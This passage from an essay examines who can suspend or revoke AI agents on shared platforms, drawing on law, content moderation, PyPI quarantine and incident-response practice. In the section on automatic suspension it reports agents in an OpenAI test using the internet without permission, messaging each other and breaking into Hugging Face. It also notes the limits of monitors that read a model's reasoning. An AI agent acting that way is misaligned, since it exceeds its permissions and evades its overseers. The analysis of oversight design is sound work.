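A platform-wide suspension burdens tenants who did nothing wrong and had no say in the decision. Neither Salesforce nor Gainsight asked them whether they would rather accept some risk than lose the connection. A hospital that relied on such an agent for appointments might have preferred to keep it running with narrower permissions, while an office that used it for marketing might have been glad to turn it off.

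A mistake on a shared system also affects more customers. On July 24, 2026, Salesforce retired one service and accidentally removed a network connection that another one needed. For about six hours, customers of its Marketing Cloud couldn't use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Six days later, Salesforce turned off a group of its customers' website agents on purpose because the links in their answers didn't work. It fixed the fault and restored service about two hours after announcing the shutdown. Some customers might have preferred an agent with broken links to no agent.

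The platform's owner may also gain from suspending an agent. Salesforce sells its own AI agents, and a company that loses Drift might buy one. There is no sign that this influenced Salesforce in August 2025, and Google cut off Drift as well.

*Delegation Rights* also objects on economic grounds to letting a platform shut out an agent whenever it likes. Users and vendors would have less reason to invest in making the agent work well there, because the platform could later demand a share of the benefit or end the arrangement. But if users have an unconditional right to bring in agents, vendors have too little reason to prevent harm to everyone else.

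The paper proposes certifying agents that meet set conditions, such as keeping logs, respecting speed limits and letting the user revoke their authority. A platform could not refuse a certified agent just for being automated, but it could still refuse one that broke the conditions. The simulations supporting this proposal use chosen numbers and don't estimate any real dispute. Certification would make it harder to shut out a competitor on a pretext. Platforms would still need emergency suspensions, because a thief can steal the tokens of a well-made agent. Drift, for example, was on Salesforce's own marketplace until the theft.

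### When the user says yes and the platform says no

With Comet, the browser agent that Amazon sued Perplexity over, the shopper is in the tenant's position. Comet works inside the shopper's Amazon account, at their request. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that it didn't allow this. According to Amazon's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it.

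On March 9, 2026, a federal court in California ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon's store for the time being. The court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access and that the shoppers' permission made no difference, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. An appeals court put the order on hold about a week later, before it took effect.

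The appeals court cancelled the order on August 4. Amazon had relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law that applies to whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. Comet's agent takes screenshots on the shopper's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions for navigating the site. Only the shopper's browser contacts Amazon. The court therefore held that the shopper accesses Amazon's computers, using the agent as a tool. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make shoppers criminals for using such a browser.

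The ruling is narrow and might not cover an agent that runs on its vendor's servers and contacts the store directly, as many do. The judges also said Amazon could still enforce its terms of service. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on September 10.

Amazon then took two steps that rest on contract law instead of the law against hacking. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, an agent from Meta, on September 20, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that the agent broke conditions they had agreed to. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of telling the appeals court something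 that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal because the ruling depended on what those servers do.

The August ruling makes it harder for Amazon to get a court to stop the vendor when a technical block fails, but it doesn't give shoppers a right to use an agent on Amazon. In practice, any of the three parties can still end the arrangement. The shopper can stop using the agent, the vendor can remove Amazon from the product, and Amazon can block the agent if it can recognise it.

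Amazon's reasons are partly about safety. It says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords, though Meta says the agent can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon also has a commercial objection, that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. Perplexity has likewise accused Amazon of being "more interested in serving you ads" than in making shopping easier. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is weaker where the shopper already has an account and could buy the same item without an agent.

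### Who can end an agent's authority?

In law, an agent is ordinarily a person who acts for another, called the principal. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, says that a principal can end an agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to. A principal who breaks that promise may owe damages, but the authority still ends. Some powers given as security, for example to a lender, are an exception.

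The same work treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so an AI agent isn't an agent in this sense. The appeals court said something similar about Comet. But the principle still carries over, so a person or company that has authorised a program to act for them should be able to withdraw that authority without asking the vendor. On a shared platform, this supports letting each tenant suspend its own copy and each user end the agent's access to their own account.

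Salesforce could cut off Drift even though the tenants, not Salesforce, had authorised Drift to act for them. Salesforce's power to do this came from owning the system and from its contracts. Blycha and colleagues distinguish access from authority, and a platform that blocks an agent ends only its access. The tenant may still be bound by an order that the agent placed an hour earlier.

Legal responsibility also gives tenants and vendors reasons to want the power to suspend an agent. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The airline was responsible because it had offered the chatbot to its customers. In a case against the software company Workday the same year, a US court let a claim proceed that a vendor of AI screening tools had acted as an employer's agent. A vendor that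 may have to pay for what its customers' copies of an agent do has a fair claim to the power to stop them.

### Duties to stop under the EU AI Act

Agency law gives principals a power to stop an agent but seldom a duty to use it. The EU's AI Act creates such duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. It divides these duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority.

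Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene or halt them safely with a stop button or something similar. Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately, as appropriate. Article 26 requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deployer that has reason to think normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

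These duties match two of the scopes on a shared platform. The deployer, usually the tenant, suspends its own copy of the agent, and the provider, usually the vendor, acts on every copy. A platform owner that only hosts the agent may be neither deployer nor provider, even though it can act fastest.

When a system identifies somebody remotely from their face or another physical trait, the Act usually requires at least two qualified people to confirm the match before the deployer relies on it. It doesn't require several people to agree before anyone stops a system. Wikipedia's bot policy has the same asymmetry, because one person can stop a bot that needed a group's agreement to start.

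The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and to August 2, 2028, for systems built into regulated products. Rules for providers of general-purpose models, the kind on which most agents run, have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2, 2026, and it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which would affect every agent built on that model.

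An unincorporated volunteer group fits these roles badly. Wikipedia's editors neither developed TomWikiAssist nor used it, so they were not its provider or its deployer. The agent's operator might have been the deployer, but the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, which could include running an agent as a hobby. An agent that edits encyclopedia articles is also unlikely to count as high-risk.

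The fit is little better when a group adopts an agent deliberately. Suppose thirty volunteers run a wiki and agree to let an agent answer readers' questions. The group may have no legal existence apart from its members, so it is unclear whether the agent works under the authority of the volunteer who installed it, the members who voted for it or the foundation that owns the servers. A company can appoint a trained employee to oversee an agent and replace that person if they leave, but volunteers can stop turning up, and no one can order another to take over. If the law held the installer responsible, volunteers might reasonably refuse to install an agent.

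### An authorised person

Some companies want to build models that let people shut them down. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models (described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). The draft puts human control ahead of completing a task, so a model must allow people to shut it down and must leave a job unfinished if the only way to finish is to get around a rule. Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft and planned to start using a revised version in 2027.

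Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took a similar view in October. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, he compared a powerful model to an employee with wide access, who may make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. He argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

Taken literally, this is a rule for unilateral revocation, since one person is enough. It is sound advice for preventing late suspensions, and a model that accepts shutdown would remove one obstacle to suspending an agent. Such a model would not have helped against the Drift thieves, who used the chatbot's tokens without going through a model.

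Nadella's principle also leaves open who authorises that person. Within one company, management can do it, but on a shared platform the tenant, the vendor and the platform owner can each authorise somebody, and those people may disagree. Suppose a tenant's manager stops a hiring agent halfway through a batch of applications because it seems to be rejecting older candidates. The vendor's on-call engineer mistakes the halt for a fault and restarts the agent. Both had their employer's permission, and only an agreement between the two companies could settle whose decision stands.

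## How do moderators and incident responders separate quick action from final judgement?

The tenant's manager and the vendor's engineer clashed because each treated a quick decision as final. Social networks and engineering teams try to separate quick decisions from final ones by letting one person or program act at once and somebody else decide later whether the action should stand.

### From a report to an outside review

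Suppose an operator in France runs an agent that answers questions on a large social network, and users report that it is giving out people's phone numbers. A moderator who reads the reports, or a program that counts them, can freeze the agent's account within minutes. The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't require the network to get anyone else's agreement first, but it regulates what happens next.

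The network must send the operator a statement of reasons by the time the freeze begins. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or rule the network is applying, whether it used automation, and how to challenge the decision. This duty doesn't cover deceptive commercial content sent in bulk.

The operator then has at least six months to complain to the network free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the review, though software may help. The Act doesn't oblige the network to lift the suspension while it reviews the complaint. A user whose report the network rejected may also complain, so the procedure can correct a failure to suspend as well as a wrongful suspension.

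Article 21 of the Act lets the operator take the dispute to a certified outside body, which must be independent and charge nothing or only a nominal fee (Hughes, 2026, *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*). Eder, Russo and colleagues count nine such bodies in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Hughes runs one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, which takes cases about six services, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. It accepts disputes over accounts suspended in the previous six months and over harmful content that a platform has left up (*Transparency Report*, Appeals Centre Europe, 2026). Certified bodies can't force a platform to accept their rulings.

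### Whose reports count

Platforms can defend against mass complaints like those in Vietnam by treating reports differently depending on who sends them. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must give priority to reports of illegal content from "trusted flaggers", organisations whose expertise a national regulator has recognised, but the platform still makes the decision. If a trusted flagger sends too many inaccurate reports, the regulator can investigate, and the flagger loses its status until the investigation ends. Platforms must also warn anyone who keeps sending plainly unfounded reports, then temporarily stop processing their reports if they continue.

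### What a reversal rate leaves out

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports European Commission figures, published in February 2026, on 165 million moderation decisions that users contested directly with platforms. The platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. The contested decisions include removed posts and reduced visibility as well as suspended accounts, so 30% isn't the reversal rate for suspensions alone.

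When 30% of appealed moderation decisions are reversed, the error rate across all decisions may be different, because users choose which ones to contest. Suppose a platform suspends 1,000 agents, 50 of them wrongly. Operators appeal 30 of the wrongful suspensions and 70 of the other 950. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, they reverse 30% of the appealed suspensions, although only 5% of all suspensions were wrong.

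Now suppose the platform wrongly suspends 400 of the 1,000, but most of the wronged operators give up. Again 30 of them appeal, along with 70 of the others. Reviewers still reverse 30%, but the true error rate is 40%. With correct reviews, the reversal rate is

(e × a) / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

where e is the share of decisions that are wrong, a is the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, and b is the share of correct decisions that people appeal. The reversal rate equals e only if a and b are the same. Reviewers also make mistakes, and they may reverse a decision because the user supplied new information.

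The outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 cases in the same period, about one for every 90,000 decisions contested inside the platforms. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, says that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide the content it needs for an independent review.

Reviewing an agent's suspension could be harder than reviewing a hidden post, because the reviewer might need to check thousands of logged actions. The operator could supply its own log, but the reviewer would then have to trust evidence from one side of the dispute. The agent may also keep working elsewhere during the review.

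### Quarantine at the Python Package Index

Administrators of the Python Package Index (PyPI), which distributes software written in Python, often receive reports that a package contains malware. Until 2024 their main remedy was to delete the whole project, which is very hard to undo. In a discussion titled *Stop Allowing deleting things from PyPI?*, an administrator wrote that restoring 35 deleted files by hand had taken about an hour. An administrator who was unsure about a report therefore had to either delete a package that might be harmless or leave up one that might be stealing passwords.

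PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes a third option, in use since August of that year. An administrator can quarantine a project without a colleague's approval. Users can't then install it in the normal way, and its owner can't change it, but PyPI keeps all its files and history. After investigating, an administrator either lifts the quarantine or deletes the project. The designers kept the controls simple because administrators often handle reports from their phones at night, at weekends and on holidays.

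The Hacker News reports that PyPI administrators quarantined the package aiocpa in November 2024 after an update turned out to contain code for stealing users' private keys. PyPI could quarantine only a whole project, so users also lost access to any earlier, harmless versions. PyPI's developers had considered quarantining single versions but judged the need too rare to justify the extra complexity. A quarantine also doesn't affect copies people have already installed.

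By the end of December 2024, PyPI administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one. Its owner had obscured the code, which PyPI forbids, and fixed the problem after an administrator wrote to them. So PyPI had no record of quarantining a project without cause. However, the administrators were judging their own decisions, and they had looked at the reports before acting.

PyPI was also considering automatic quarantine, which would remove that check. It proposed counting reports from "observers", security researchers whom it had approved to report malware, differently from those of other users. Two observers could together trigger a quarantine, as could one observer and one other user. In symbols, the software would quarantine a project when

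o + min(u, 1) ≥ 2

where o is the number of observers who have reported the project and u is the number of other users. A thousand ordinary accounts would count as one, so a crowd could not trigger a quarantine without an observer. An attacker who took over one observer's account would need only one ordinary account as well. PyPI presented this as one idea among several and had not settled what makes a report credible.

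Outsiders may not know why a package has disappeared. jonyoder's *Detecting Quarantined Packages* describes how a developer who keeps records of packages had to infer a quarantine by comparing responses from two parts of PyPI's website. A project that suspends an agent could avoid this by putting a notice on the agent's page.

Quarantine is a good model for an agent's account, since administrators can block the account and keep its history. A quarantined package is a fixed set of files that a reviewer can inspect, but the operator usually controls an agent's instructions and model and can change them during the review.

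### One person in charge

Engineers who run large online services have a similar rule for emergencies. Google's *Managing Incidents* tells the story of Mary, an engineer whose company's data centres are failing one after another. While she looks for the cause, her colleague Malcolm changes the system without telling her, and the remaining servers crash. Malcolm meant well, and *Managing Incidents* attributes the crash to a lack of coordination.

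In Google's method, one incident commander assigns the work and keeps a running record, and only the operations team may change the system. Each person can act freely within their own role. At the end of a shift, the commander must hand over explicitly and wait for the next person to accept. A project could likewise name one person who may restart a suspended agent during the investigation. That would have prevented the clash between the tenant's manager and the vendor's engineer, if both companies had agreed to it.

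The method works only if people decide beforehand who has authority. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises organisations to write down which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. Senior managers may keep the decision on drastic steps, such as shutting down a critical service, while incident handlers contain smaller problems themselves. For AI agents, an on-call engineer might be allowed to suspend one account but need a manager's approval to stop every customer's copy of the agent.

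Google tells its engineers to "stop the bleeding", restore service and preserve the evidence for finding the cause. Engineers can limit a fault before they understand it. Nelson and colleagues write that defenders sometimes wait, letting an attacker continue in an isolated system so they can watch. They warn that this can be dangerous because the attacker may gain more access in the meantime.

Google also advises declaring an incident early, because closing a minor incident is easier than organising a response hours late. One of its tests is whether the problem is still unsolved after an hour of concentrated work, which would be too slow for an agent that makes 20 bad edits a minute.

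After an incident, Nelson and colleagues recommend a meeting where everyone involved reviews what happened and how well the response worked. Many engineering teams hold such reviews without blame, looking for flaws in the system instead of someone to punish. People then have less reason to hide their mistakes or to fear acting next time. This approach suits honest mistakes, such as misreading a log, but not abuse, such as suspending a rival's agent out of spite.

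### Why people with the right to stop don't use it

Many dangerous industries give every worker the authority to stop a job that looks unsafe. In a survey of nearly 2,000 energy workers at 90 companies, almost everybody said they were comfortable doing so, according to Platform Magazine's *White Paper now available following largest ever Process Safety Workforce Survey*. But research on actual decisions finds more hesitation.

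Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) found in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* that stopping work depends on circumstances as well as on a worker's willingness. Workers in their focus groups mentioned fear of how others would react, doubts about their own credibility and worries about losing their jobs. A safety manager interviewed by SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, said that newcomers hesitate and that colleagues may insist the job has always been done this way.

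In hospitals, a nurse who thinks a patient is getting worse can call a rapid response team without a doctor's permission. But the nurses in *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, a study of nurses' experiences, usually contacted the patient's own doctors first and waited for an answer. One nurse whose doctor had already told her to do nothing wondered, "am I going behind your back here". A new volunteer on a wiki might feel the same about suspending an agent that a respected administrator runs.

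Workers stop more readily when stopping doesn't feel like a confrontation. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports on three months a researcher spent riding along with six repair crews at a water company. The crews often stopped a job, usually by handing it to a better-equipped crew, and saw this as finding the best way to finish the work rather than as a safety decision. Safety checklists seldom made them stop, because the next crew would probably face the same problem.

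Six crews at one company can't establish a general rule, but the result suggests that a wiki could keep a list where people can pick up a suspended bot's tasks. An administrator could then suspend a risky bot without leaving its work undone.

A written policy can help too, because workers can point to it when they stop a job. But as Havinga and colleagues note, it may also turn the right to stop into a duty, giving managers someone to blame after an accident. They cite the safety researcher David Woods, who considers it essential to support people who stop work for safety reasons, even when they turn out to be wrong. Similarly, an administrator who suspends an agent in good faith shouldn't lose their powers if the suspension turns out to be a mistake.

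### Letting a program decide

An automated monitor can act at any hour and without worrying about offending colleagues. OpenAI turned towards automatic suspension after the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, August 26, 2026) says that in late May an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission and leaving one another messages. The people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. A security alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests on July 19.

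OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning as it works, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying the incident.

Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An unresolved alert therefore leads to a suspension, whereas under most voting rules an unresolved case leaves the agent running. The rule still depends on a person responding, but OpenAI's stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", and on September 2 it told two members of Congress that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities, according to The Next Web (2026).

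OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a program, already in use for its customers, that reviews what an agent is doing and can stop the conversation, for example when the agent may be about to delete data without permission. The review runs alongside the agent's work, so the agent may finish deleting the data before the monitor reacts. OpenAI says that a flag doesn't prove the agent disobeyed, and that the monitor may flag legitimate work or miss a real problem. The monitor doesn't cover every way of connecting to OpenAI's models. An alert reporting a pause confirms only that OpenAI has registered the block, not that the agent has stopped.

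Even an accurate monitor can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 10 of 10,000 agents are harmful, and a monitor flags nine of those 10 but also one in every 200 harmless agents. If every flagged agent is suspended, about 50 of the 59 suspensions, or 85%, will be wrongful. Suspending all 59 may still be worthwhile. Under the test for pausing an agent across a federation, it does less harm than leaving them running if a harmful agent does more than about 5.6 times as much damage per hour as a harmless one does good.

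### Who answers for a false alarm?

When OpenAI's monitor is wrong, the customer bears most of the consequences. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, a ChatGPT user can sometimes read the findings and let the agent continue. A developer using OpenAI's API can't resume a stopped conversation, and the alert may not include a reason. OpenAI tells customers to have someone compare the agent's actions with the work it was meant to do. That person can judge whether the agent did anything wrong but can't change the monitor.

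Whoever sets the monitor's threshold should therefore be responsible for false alarms, since only they can reduce the number of mistakes. On a commercial platform this would be the company. It could publish how often people overturn its automatic suspensions, although that figure would have the same flaw as the reversal rate for moderation. It would be better to review a random sample of all suspensions, including uncontested ones, and a sample of the agents that the monitor did not suspend.

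Outsiders would also need access to the records. Greg Casar, one of the two members of Congress, called OpenAI's answers about the July incident insufficient because the company had not released the logs (Rep. Greg Casar's office, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). As with the social networks, the company whose decisions were in question controlled the evidence.

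### When nobody is on call

These practices assume that people are available to act quickly and to review the action. Google can hand an incident to an office in another time zone, and OpenAI can page its security staff. A volunteer project may have nobody on call. Even PyPI, which much of the software industry depends on, had only one full-time security employee in 2024, and it judged that asking its volunteers for more hours was unsustainable.

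A week has 168 hours, so one employee working 40 of them covers less than a quarter. Five volunteers splitting the week equally would each be on call for almost 34 hours, on top of their jobs, and no manager can require them to answer. A rule that staff must respond within 30 minutes is of little use to a project with no staff.

An automatic monitor can suspend an agent at 2 a.m., but an agent suspended by mistake stays suspended until a volunteer wakes up and reviews the case. If a night without the agent would do real harm, as with a bot that removes vandalism, the project might have the monitor slow the bot down instead of stopping it.

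A volunteer project could also rely on another organisation's staff. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider authorising their internet and cloud providers to contain certain attacks automatically, under a contract that states what the provider may do. They add that a provider with this much access could itself be hacked or employ someone dishonest. A wiki could similarly let on-call staff at the foundation that owns its servers suspend an agent overnight. Those staff may not know what the agent is for, so the volunteers would need to give them a short list of agents not to suspend without phoning someone first.

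## Which rules let one person act quickly without abusing the power?

An employee on night duty, or whichever administrator is awake, may have to suspend an agent before anyone else has looked at the case. Colleagues can still control that power with rules about how long the suspension lasts, who can lift it and what consequences the person who ordered it faces.

### Suspensions that lapse

The simplest rule is that one person can suspend an agent immediately, but the suspension expires after, say, 24 hours unless a group ratifies it. Someone with a grudge then can't shut an agent out permanently by acting once and ignoring the complaints. In the earlier example of five administrators, if three had to ratify each suspension, almost no harmless agents would stay suspended past the first day, but about one in six harmful agents would restart.

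Governments face a similar problem in emergencies. In 2004 Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a rule for the aftermath of terrorist attacks. The government could use emergency powers on its own for a week or two, until the legislature met. A simple majority could then extend them for two or three months. Each further extension would last two months and need a larger majority: first 60%, then 70%, then 80%. Ackerman expected governments to use their powers with more restraint if they knew they would soon need their opponents' votes. South Africa's constitution has a shorter version of this rule, in which later renewals need the votes of 60% of all members of the National Assembly.

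One of Ackerman's reasons, that six months in detention disrupts a life far more than a week does, also applies to agents, because an operator's losses grow as a suspension continues. But unlike public panic, which fades with time, a fault in an agent lasts until somebody repairs it. With five administrators, an 80% rule needs four votes, so a harmful agent could resume work because two of them were on holiday. Rising majorities therefore suit a suspension during an investigation. Afterwards, the group should be able to remove the agent by its ordinary majority.

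The main objection is that renewal becomes routine. In December 2016 France's National Assembly voted 299 to 32 to extend the state of emergency that had followed the Paris attacks a year earlier (Asgeirsson 2019, *France Votes Yet Again to Extend the State of Emergency*). It was the fifth extension. Human Rights Watch's *France Emergency Renewal Risks Normalizing Extraordinary Powers* (2016) warned that with each renewal the emergency "slowly becomes the new norm". More than 90% of the votes were in favour, so even Ackerman's last threshold would not have stopped the extension. It would have failed South Africa's test, however, because 299 votes is only 52% of the Assembly's 577 seats. A project that adopts rising majorities has to decide whether an absent administrator counts as a vote against.

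In the United States, a 1976 law requires Congress to meet every six months to consider whether each national emergency should continue. Cole (2004) wrote in a reply to Ackerman that Congress had never done so. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) noted that the president had just renewed a 40-year-old emergency about Iran. Diamond (2026) reports in *One Emergency After Another* that in January 2026 the president extended a national energy emergency for another year without further explanation. These emergencies continue if legislators do nothing, and Congress can end one against the president's wishes only with a two-thirds majority.

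Reversing that default might help less than it seems. When senators proposed that emergencies end unless Congress approved them, the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most, though emergencies might become fewer or shorter. Adding safeguards to an emergency power can also make it more permanent. An analysis published by the Global Campus of Human Rights found that British members of parliament mostly accepted each renewal of anti-terrorism powers and worked on better review and appeal procedures, which helped to embed the powers.

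The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) warns that renewal debates may be short, poorly attended and badly informed, and suggests having an independent reviewer report to the legislature beforehand. A volunteer project could ask someone who had no part in the suspension to write half a page on whether the fault still exists.

Cole also pointed out that most detentions would happen in the first weeks, before the rising majorities took effect. A ratification vote the next day would likewise come too late if someone suspended a vandalism filter for an hour in order to vandalise pages. People may also get the same result by other means. Cole observed that US authorities made nearly all their domestic detentions after the September 11 attacks without using emergency powers. A maintainer who fails to keep an agent suspended could reject each of its proposals.

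Finally, someone could let a suspension lapse and order it again the next day. The *Article One Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would restrict the president from redeclaring an emergency that Congress had not approved within 30 days. A similar 2025 bill, reproduced on congress.wiki, would keep that restriction in place for the rest of the president's term.

### Making the accuser pay

Computer scientists have studied a different check for networks with no central authority that are made up of small devices, such as sensors scattered over a battlefield. Each device needs a credential to take part. If devices exclude one another by vote, an attacker who captures enough of them can vote out the rest. An attacker can also avoid exclusion by misbehaving in front of fewer devices than the vote requires.

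*Suicide for the Common Good* (Clulow and Moore, 2006) proposed that a single node could exclude another by giving up its own credential. The accusing node broadcasts a signed message that names both, and every node that verifies the signature blocks both. An attacker can still make false accusations, but each captured node can make only one. Three captured nodes could therefore exclude only three honest nodes, whereas in a system where three votes exclude a node, they could work together to exclude every honest node around them.

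According to Clulow and Moore, the scheme works only if losing one honest node does less harm than leaving a bad one in the network, and if honest nodes put the network ahead of themselves. It is also unsuitable where everyone can verify the evidence, because the accuser then doesn't need to prove its sincerity. On a shared site, everyone can often see in the log what an agent did, so a sacrifice would add little.

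*New Strategies for Revocation in Ad-Hoc Networks* (Moore, Clulow and colleagues, 2007) describes ways to abuse the scheme. An attacker can make a captured node misbehave openly so that many honest nodes give up their credentials at once to revoke it. The paper's remedy is to make each accuser wait a random time and to have the network accept only the earliest accusation. An attacker can also sacrifice an unimportant node to remove an important one. On a wiki, someone could similarly sacrifice a day-old account to suspend a bot that thousands of readers rely on.

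### When would anyone volunteer?

*Revocation Games in Ephemeral Networks* (Raya, Manshaei and colleagues, 2008) uses game theory to compare voting, abstaining and self-sacrifice. In its model, cars exchange road warnings by radio, and some cars, the attackers, send false ones. Each car's software acts in its owner's interest. The cars take turns responding to an attacker. A car loses nothing by abstaining, v by voting and 1 by sacrificing its current identity, where v is less than 1. One sacrifice or a set number of votes excludes the attacker.

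Suppose first that the attacker does the same total harm no matter when the others exclude it. Each owner then does best to leave the job to cars whose turn comes later, so only the last ones act. In the researchers' simulation, the last cars had driven out of range before their turn, so they excluded no attackers.

If the harm grows by δ with every turn, owners have a reason to act early. A car votes if enough others remain to complete the vote and

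v + (r − 1) × δ < 1

where r is the number of votes still needed. The left side is the cost of voting plus the harm done while the others vote, and the right side is the cost of a sacrifice. The simulation used v = 0.02 and δ = 0.1. With these values, voting is cheaper as long as no more than ten votes are needed.

The researchers then simulated 303 cars in Manhattan to compare an adaptive protocol that follows these conditions with one that relies only on sacrifice and one that always requires five votes. The adaptive and sacrifice-only protocols were both good at excluding attackers, but the sacrifice-only protocol also removed many more honest cars and had the highest overall losses. Five-vote decisions took longest. They led to the lowest losses when attackers were rare, because they spared honest cars, but those losses rose faster as attackers became more common.

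Raya and colleagues also estimated how many votes to require, by choosing the n that minimises

n + M / n

where M is the number of attackers. The first term is the time spent voting, and the second is the number of honest cars that the attackers could exclude by voting together. The total is lowest when n is the square root of M. With nine attackers, three votes give a total of 6, compared with 10 for a single vote. In the simulation, one vote was usually best. The formula leaves out honest mistakes, though, and people judging an agent's behaviour will make some, so it probably sets the number too low for them.

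### A milder penalty

If volunteers had to give up their membership to stop an agent, nearly all would be discouraged from doing it, much as MakerDAO's shutdown put the whole burden on those who triggered it. *Fast exclusion of errant devices from vehicular networks* (Moore, Raya and colleagues, 2008) tested a lighter penalty in car networks, where a car that accuses another can still receive messages but temporarily can't send warnings.

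In their simulation, a bad car could mislead each honest one for 0.6 seconds on average, compared with 2.9 seconds under voting and 29.8 with no exclusion. But the scheme worked badly when cars made mistakes. When each minute of contact carried a 5% chance of a false alarm, cars ended up ignoring 12% of their honest neighbours, while under voting even a 10% chance caused no trouble. The researchers suggested, but had not yet tested, combining the two, so that the accuser could send warnings again once enough others had voted to confirm the accusation.

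The combination would also work well for people. A maintainer who suspends an agent could lose the power to single-handedly suspend another until colleagues have decided the case. They would keep all their other permissions and would get this power back even if colleagues overruled them, unless they had acted in bad faith. A hostile maintainer could then stop only one agent at a time.

An attacker could still use an obviously harmful agent as bait, wait for the only maintainer who is awake to suspend it, and then start a second agent that the maintainer could not suspend. Treating all of one operator's agents as a single case would help if people knew who the operator was. A project could instead reward people for suspensions that colleagues confirm. Bilogrevic, Manshaei and colleagues use incentives of this kind for network nodes in *Optimal Revocations in Ephemeral Networks*. But rewards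 could also encourage volunteers to go looking for agents to suspend.

### Why restarting should be harder than stopping

Suppose any administrator can suspend or restore an agent alone. If each of five administrators independently has a 70% chance of wanting to suspend a harmful agent, there is an 83% chance that they disagree. One suspends the agent, another restores it, and the first suspends it again. If the two check equally often and always reverse each other, the agent runs about half the time. If one checks more often, that administrator's choice is in force for longer. Similar reversals happened at RubyGems, where maintainers lost their access, regained it and lost it again within nine days.

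If one person can stop the agent but two must agree to restart it, nobody can reverse a suspension alone. The two shouldn't include the operator or the person who ordered the suspension, who would be judging their own decision. That person also shouldn't be able to suspend the agent again as soon as it restarts, as under Wikipedia's rule against wheel warring. For the next week, they could need a colleague's agreement to suspend it, while everyone else could still do so alone.

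Ackerman took a related idea from the Roman Republic, where a consul could appoint someone else as dictator in an emergency, but not himself. By his count, Rome had about ninety dictators in three centuries, and none exceeded the six-month limit. Similarly, a project could require a second person's agreement when a maintainer wants to suspend an agent that competes with the maintainer's own agent.

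A small group may have too few people left to review a suspension. If a project has five maintainers, excluding the agent's operator and the person who ordered the suspension leaves three to vote. If restoring the agent still took three votes, a single absence would block it. The project should set the threshold as a share of the eligible voters, such as two-thirds.

### Scope, records, rotas and silence

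One person acting alone should be able to suspend one agent's access but change nothing else, especially not the list of maintainers. Some powers can be limited to a single operation, as StakeWise's was. A narrow suspension may miss the agent's other accounts, so two maintainers acting together should be able to extend it to them.

The site's software should automatically record who suspended what and when in a public log, so that nobody can leave a suspension out. Ackerman worried that a government needing more and more votes would hide its mistakes, so he wanted opposition members to hold most seats on the oversight committees and see every document. If a project can't publish its evidence for security reasons, it could likewise show all of it to the maintainers who doubt that the suspension was justified. However, a hostile maintainer can still hide their motive by logging a plausible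 reason.

A rota can pass duty between time zones so that whoever receives an alert is awake. The others on the rota should still be able to suspend the agent, in case the person on duty ignores the alert.

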